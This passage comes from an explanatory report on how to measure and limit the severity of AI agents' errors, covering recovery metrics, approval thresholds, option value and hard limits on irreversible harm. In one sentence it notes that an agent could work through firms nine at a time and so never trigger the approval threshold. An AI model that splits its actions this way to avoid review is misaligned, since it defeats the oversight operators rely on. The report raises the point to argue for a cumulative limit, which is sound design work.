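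The recovery value does not affect a flaw's CVSS rating. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification from the non-profit that owns the standard, lists recovery as a supplemental metric, which adds information about a flaw without changing its score. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, guidance from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also states that these values do not change the score. Two otherwise identical flaws get the same rating even if a system recovers by itself from one and never recovers from the other.

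One argument for keeping recovery separate from the score is that whoever rates a flaw usually doesn't know what backups its users have, and the same flaw may be a nuisance at one company and a disaster at another. Reporting recovery beside the score also avoids having to decide how many points "irrecoverable" is worth. The drawback is that anyone who sorts flaws by score won't see differences in recovery, and sorting is the main reason for having a single score.

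### Threshold rules

A threshold rule checks each dimension separately and triggers a response if any one crosses its limit. The booking company could require human approval for any action that can't be undone, reaches more than 10 firms, or would take more than 12 hours to repair. The email in case D would need approval because it can't be undone, even though it interrupts nobody's service. A low value on one dimension can't cancel a high value on another, which is the main advantage over multiplying or averaging.

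The thresholds can let a more harmful change through and stop a less harmful one. A change that reaches 9 firms and takes 11 hours to repair goes ahead without approval, although its failure would cause 5,940 user-minutes of disruption, while a change that reaches 11 firms and takes 5 minutes to repair needs approval, although its failure would cause only 55. An agent that works through the firms nine at a time could also reach all 200 in 23 runs without needing approval, so the company would need a limit on the running total as well. A threshold rule also doesn't rank errors above the threshold by severity.

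The reversibility criterion for the EU AI Act's high-risk list, in Article 7, is looser. The European Commission considers it alongside other criteria, such as how many people a harm could affect, but the Act gives them no points or weights, so two officials could agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. The one fixed rule is that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. The ten-minute cut to a hospital's phone line could fall under that rule if a patient came to harm.

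The criterion applies to categories of use, not single errors. But a company could copy its structure by using judgement for most cases and, for a few, a fixed rule that nobody may override.

### What each method does with an unknown value

Early in an incident, at least one dimension is usually unknown. For most of the weekend that PocketOS was without its database, for example, it didn't know whether the loss was reversible. When a dimension is unknown, methods that would give the same result with complete information can give opposite results, because they treat the missing information differently.

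| Method | What happens to an unknown value | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's user-minutes | Counts everyone potentially affected | Too high |
| Nagaraj and Lee's product | No rule, so somebody has to estimate the factor | Depends on the estimate |
| GuardedAct's rollback confidence | Gives each type of repair a standard r, and counts nothing for services missing from its map | Too confident when the map is incomplete |
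| NCCIC's demo | Counts an option nobody has selected as 0 | Too low |
| CVSS 4.0, threat and environment | Assumes the highest severity | Too high |
| CVSS 4.0, recovery | Leaves the score unchanged | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | No general rule | Depends on the officials |
| Waghmare and Sufi's classes | Treats a call it does not recognise as irreversible | Too high |

NCCIC warns that a score from its demo is not accurate until somebody has made a selection for every item. This matters most at the start of an incident. In the example with equal weights, the emailed customer list scores 32.5, but only 20 if nobody has selected a recoverability level yet, which puts it below the booking outage at 25. CISA's procedure reduces this risk by requiring agencies to report within an hour with their best estimate and to send updates as they learn more. But somebody still has to enter the estimate,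 because a blank field and a reassuring one look the same in the score.

CVSS assumes the worst case when nobody has studied how attackers use a flaw, but makes no adjustment when nobody knows whether systems recover from it.

Before an agent acts, the cautious default is usually right, because if it is wrong, a person just gets an unnecessary question. But these questions add up. At GuardedAct's strictest threshold, people had to review 80% of actions, and fewer faults got repaired. Operators can reduce the number of unnecessary questions by finding out the missing value in advance, for example by testing once whether a backup restores and recording the result.

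After an error, a single default figure can be too high or too low. An hour after the booking company's calendars disappear, an engineer may not know whether the backup works. If it does, the company is in case B and the figure is 48,000 user-minutes. If it doesn't, the company is in case C and the figure is 2,880,000 or more. At that point, the report should give both figures, explain that the sixty-fold gap depends on whether the backup works, and record the time. The engineer can replace the range with one figure once somebody has tested the backup.

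## Why irreversible harm resists a single score

The booking company can test a backup to find out which of its two figures is right, but no test will settle how to score case D. The company knows that a stranger has the customer list, but it has no way to say how many hours of lost service that equals. Some researchers argue that permanent harm is different in kind and needs separate treatment, but their arguments support different conclusions. The oldest argument, from environmental economics, supports putting a price on permanence.

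### What it costs to close off a choice

Suppose the company's agent finds an old archive of bookings. Deleting it now saves $10,000. There is a 20% chance that the archive will prove to be worth $40,000, for example in a tax dispute, and the company will know within a year. If it waits until then, it can keep the archive or delete it for a smaller saving of $9,000.

| Choice | Archive proves worthless (80%) | Archive proves valuable (20%) | Expected value |
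|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep for ever | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | 40 | 15.2 |

An agent that compares only deleting with keeping will delete, because 10 is more than 8. Waiting is worth 15.2 because the agent can learn something while the choice is still open, so deleting at once forgoes 5.2. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for natural areas that can't be restored once developed. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the reasoning doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

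The value of waiting depends on the chance to learn, which the OECD lists as a third condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the company would know no more in a year than it does today, waiting would be worth only 9 and it should delete the archive now. But even if a review in a year's time would recognise a valuable archive only half the time, waiting would be worth 12.1. With a reliable review, waiting is the best choice whenever the chance that the archive is valuable exceeds about 3%, whereas the simple comparison favours deletion until that chance reaches 25%.

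Economists measure this value in two ways. One is the value of learning, the difference between waiting with new information (15.2) and waiting without it (9), which is 6.2 here. The other is how much waiting adds over the best choice available today, which is 5.2. Fisher treated the two as equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ and gives a rule for using the first. Under that rule, the company should delete now only if the advantage over keeping the archive for ever, which is 2, exceeds the value of learning (6.2) plus the value of being able to delete later even without new information (1).

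If the agent deletes the archive without asking, then on the day of the deletion the expected cost of its error is 5.2. A year later, the company will find that the error either left it 1 better off than waiting would have or cost it 30. A severity report should therefore specify whether its figure is an expected cost or an actual outcome.

Option value, the value of keeping a choice open, is a good reason to delay irreversible actions when waiting does little harm. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion takes effect gives customers time to discover that they didn't want it. But option value doesn't show that permanent harm is different in kind, since the whole calculation is in dollars. Adding it corrects a score that leaves out the lost choice, provided somebody can estimate what that choice was worth.

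### Why a reserve may not help

Banks hold financial reserves against unusually large losses, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that no equivalent exists for irreversible harm from agents. A reserve works because it is in the same unit as the losses, a dollar offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and a later payment can make up for an earlier loss. An agent's operator relies on controls such as human review, rollback and narrow permissions, which substitute for one another less easily, since extra reviewers, for example, can't restore a database.

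The third property matters most. If a stranger has copied a customer list, paying from a reserve doesn't remove the copy. Nagaraj and Lee also include irrevocable payments, but the argument is weaker there. If an agent sends $80,000 of a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank may never recover it, but it can repay the customer from its reserve. The reserve argument therefore holds only for the part of a harm that money can't compensate, and the size of that part varies from one harm to another.

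They also prove a theorem about controls. Their model divides financial harm into a recoverable part and a part caused by irreversible actions. The operator can invest in review, in rollback, and in prevention, which makes a share of the irreversible actions impossible. The limit applies to expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 1% of customer sessions. Without prevention, however much the operator spends on review and rollback,

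expected shortfall ≥ θ × p / 0.01

where θ is the smallest loss an irreversible action causes and p, which must be at most 1% for this form of the result, is the chance of such an action in a session.

In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%. The worst 1% of sessions includes all the sessions with an irreversible loss, which make up about 59% of that group. The average loss over the group is therefore at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,700. The simulated average was $147,979, because most irreversible losses were well above the $50,000 minimum. The limit was $2,500, so no amount of review and rollback could meet it. The cheapest combination of controls that met it made about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible. The parameters are illustrative.

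The result depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Given this, the conclusion follows almost immediately, since neither review nor rollback affects the irreversible part. The assumption applies to the email in case D and to the PocketOS deletion, where the command took effect before anyone could review it. It would not apply to a system that holds each payment until a person approves it.

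Nagaraj and Lee accept this. If review blocks the action with probability q, they write, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, and the result is an "architecture claim" and not a universal law. Applying that factor to their simulated figure shows how good the review would have to be:

$147,979 × (1 − q) ≤ $2,500, so q ≥ 98.3%

This assumes no other losses. A reviewer who caught 90% of the bad transfers, the rate for human-checked actions in one of their simulations, would leave an expected shortfall of about $14,800, nearly six times the limit. People can probably reach 98% only if they have few enough requests to check each one.

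The disagreement is partly about terms. Nagaraj and Lee call it prevention when the agent can only request an irreversible action and a separate system with its own authorisation carries it out. Many companies would call that human review. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on monitoring that starts after the action, but a weak one against checks that software enforces beforehand.

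### Harms with no agreed exchange rate

Combining different harms into a single score requires a common unit. Sunstein (1994), in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, calls goods incommensurable when people do not assess them along a single metric. Nagaraj and Lee apply this idea to AI agents. They see no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars or rule breaches, and they argue that choosing a rate hides a value judgement in a constant.

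The alternative is a profile, which reports each kind of harm separately. Suppose the booking company has had three incidents:

| Incident | Customer records leaked | Hours of lost service, added up across firms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 300 | 120 |
| February | 300 | 10 |
| March | 20 | 200 |

January was worse than February because it leaked the same number of records and took up more hours. January and March can't be ranked without an exchange rate between records and hours, because January leaked 280 more records and March took up 80 more hours.

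The company still doesn't need an exact rate. January was worse than March if a leaked record is worse than about 17 minutes (80/280 of an hour) of lost service at one firm. If everyone involved agrees that it is, they can rank the incidents even if one person equates a leaked record with an hour of lost service and another with a month. The exact rate matters only when reasonable values fall on both sides of the break-even point.

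Profiles become harder to compare as they include more measures. If two incidents differ on two unrelated measures, there is a 50% chance that one is worse on both. With four unrelated measures, the chance that one is worse on all four is 1 in 8. Real measures are often related, which makes a clear ranking more likely, but a company that records ten kinds of harm will often have to decide for itself which incident was worse.

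One objection to incommensurability is that people price permanent losses all the time. Courts award damages for deaths and lasting injuries, and insurers sell cover for them. Christmas (2017) makes a related argument in *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment*, that incommensurability threatens only shadow pricing, in which an analyst assigns a price to something nobody trades, and not actual market prices.

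This reply works better for some victims than for others. The rental firms have contracts with the booking company and could negotiate a payment for each hour of lost service or each leaked record. Their customers never agreed to any price for their privacy, so any figure for that loss is a shadow price. A court's award doesn't supply the missing price either, because it sets what somebody owes after the harm, not what the victim would have accepted beforehand. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. Still, awards show that institutions can agree on a figure when they have to, which weakens the claim that no figure is possible.

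### Permanent harm can be trivial

Permanence alone is a weak guide to severity. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible" because time is linear. The R4 class in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme covers both a mistaken meeting reminder to a customer and a ruinous disclosure. A separate rule for irreversible harm therefore needs a minimum size of harm, and choosing that minimum requires some of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

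A reversible action can also do grave harm, for example if a patient dies during the ten-minute cut to the hospital's phone line. This is a strong objection to judging severity by the class of the action, but a weaker one to treating irreversible harm separately, because the death is itself irreversible. Assessors will miss the death if they consider whether the command could be undone instead of what harm remains after the repair.

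Refusing to trade irreversible harm against other things is most difficult when every option risks some. Suppose the archive contains customers' home addresses. If the company keeps it, an intruder may copy the addresses. If the company deletes it, it may lose records that nobody can recreate. Waiting a year avoids the second risk but prolongs the first. A rule against any irreversible risk forbids all three choices, so it gives no guidance.

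The company has to compare the risks by size and probability, but it doesn't need one formula for everything. If the chance of a break-in is one in a thousand a year and the chance of needing the records is one in five, most people could decide to keep the archive for another year without an exchange rate between the two harms, unless leaking the addresses would be far more serious than losing the records. It might be better still to delete the addresses and keep the booking totals.

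### A category, a limit or a weight

A company that accepts both the arguments and the replies can report irreversible harm in a separate category, set a hard limit on it, or give it a very high weight within a single score.

| | Separate category | Hard limit | Very high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Reports the permanent part on its own line | Rules out actions above a set risk or size | Multiplies the permanent part before adding it |
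| Can a large benefit justify the harm? | Left to whoever reads the report | No | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Does it rank two options that both carry permanent risk? | Only if one is worse in every respect | Only if they fall on opposite sides of the limit | Yes |
| What somebody must choose | What counts as permanent | The limit and the period it covers | The weight |
| Main weakness | Gives no decision by itself | Treats everything on one side of the limit alike | Many trivial cases can outweigh a grave one |

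The law already has a separate category for irreversible harm. Boyer-Kassem, a philosopher of science, quotes the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against "serious or irreversible damage". The category triggers a precaution, but cost still counts in the decision. Read literally, the wording also covers harm that is irreversible but trivial, so the category doesn't account for size. For an agent's errors, a separate category works best in incident reports. In case D, a separate line would give the number of people on the list and what the list contained. But if the company sorted incidents by that category first, one mistaken reminder would rank above a four-hour outage at 200 firms.

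A weight avoids that result only if it reflects the size of each permanent harm. If the company counts every irreversible act as 1,000 user-minutes, 48 mistaken reminders score the same as the 48,000 user-minutes in case B. Even with a high weight, a large enough benefit can justify the harm. If a leaked record counts as $1,000, an action that leaks 200 records and saves $200,001 scores as worth doing. Nagaraj and Lee argue for hard limits partly for this reason, to separate harms that no benefit can justify from harms that a very large benefit can.

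A hard limit that allows a small probability of catastrophe per session can still allow many catastrophes over many sessions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the limit was a 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe per session. Review alone kept the chance at about 0.066%, which is within the limit. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes, and the limit would allow 1,000. A per-session limit therefore needs a yearly limit as well, and setting any limit above zero means deciding how much permanent harm to accept.

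A hard limit is not always the strictest rule. In the example with the $2,500 limit on expected shortfall, that limit required preventing about 99% of the irreversible actions. The separate limit on the probability of a catastrophe required preventing only about 90%, so it made no difference to the result. Nagaraj and Lee note that other parameters could reverse this. A company should check which limit actually constrains the agent rather than assume it is the most strongly worded one.

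The probability that an agent causes a particular harm falls to zero only if the agent can't take the action that causes it. An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, although someone else could still delete them by mistake. Waghmare and Sufi's policy for R4 is less strict. It never lets the agent act alone, but it leaves the decision to a person, who can still accept a permanent loss in exchange for a benefit.

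These responses suit different decisions. The booking company could set a hard limit on a few actions that the agent doesn't need and that might do grave permanent harm, such as deleting backups or sending customer lists outside the company. For the archive, an estimate of option value is more useful than a ban, because somebody can estimate the harms of both deleting and keeping. After an error, a profile with a separate line for the permanent harm keeps the most information. A weight is useful for sorting hundreds of small incidents, as long as the company also tries a lower and a higher weight to see whether the order changes.

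Someone also needs the authority to choose. Nagaraj and Lee would let the finance department set the limit on monetary loss, the security or privacy office the limit on exposed data, and the compliance department the limit on breaches of rules. A risk committee or the board would decide how to trade one kind of harm against another, and the board, lawyers or a regulator would set the hard limits. In a small company, one person may fill all these roles, but that person can still decide in advance whether a leaked record is worse than 17 minutes of lost service, which is easier than deciding while rental firms are calling.
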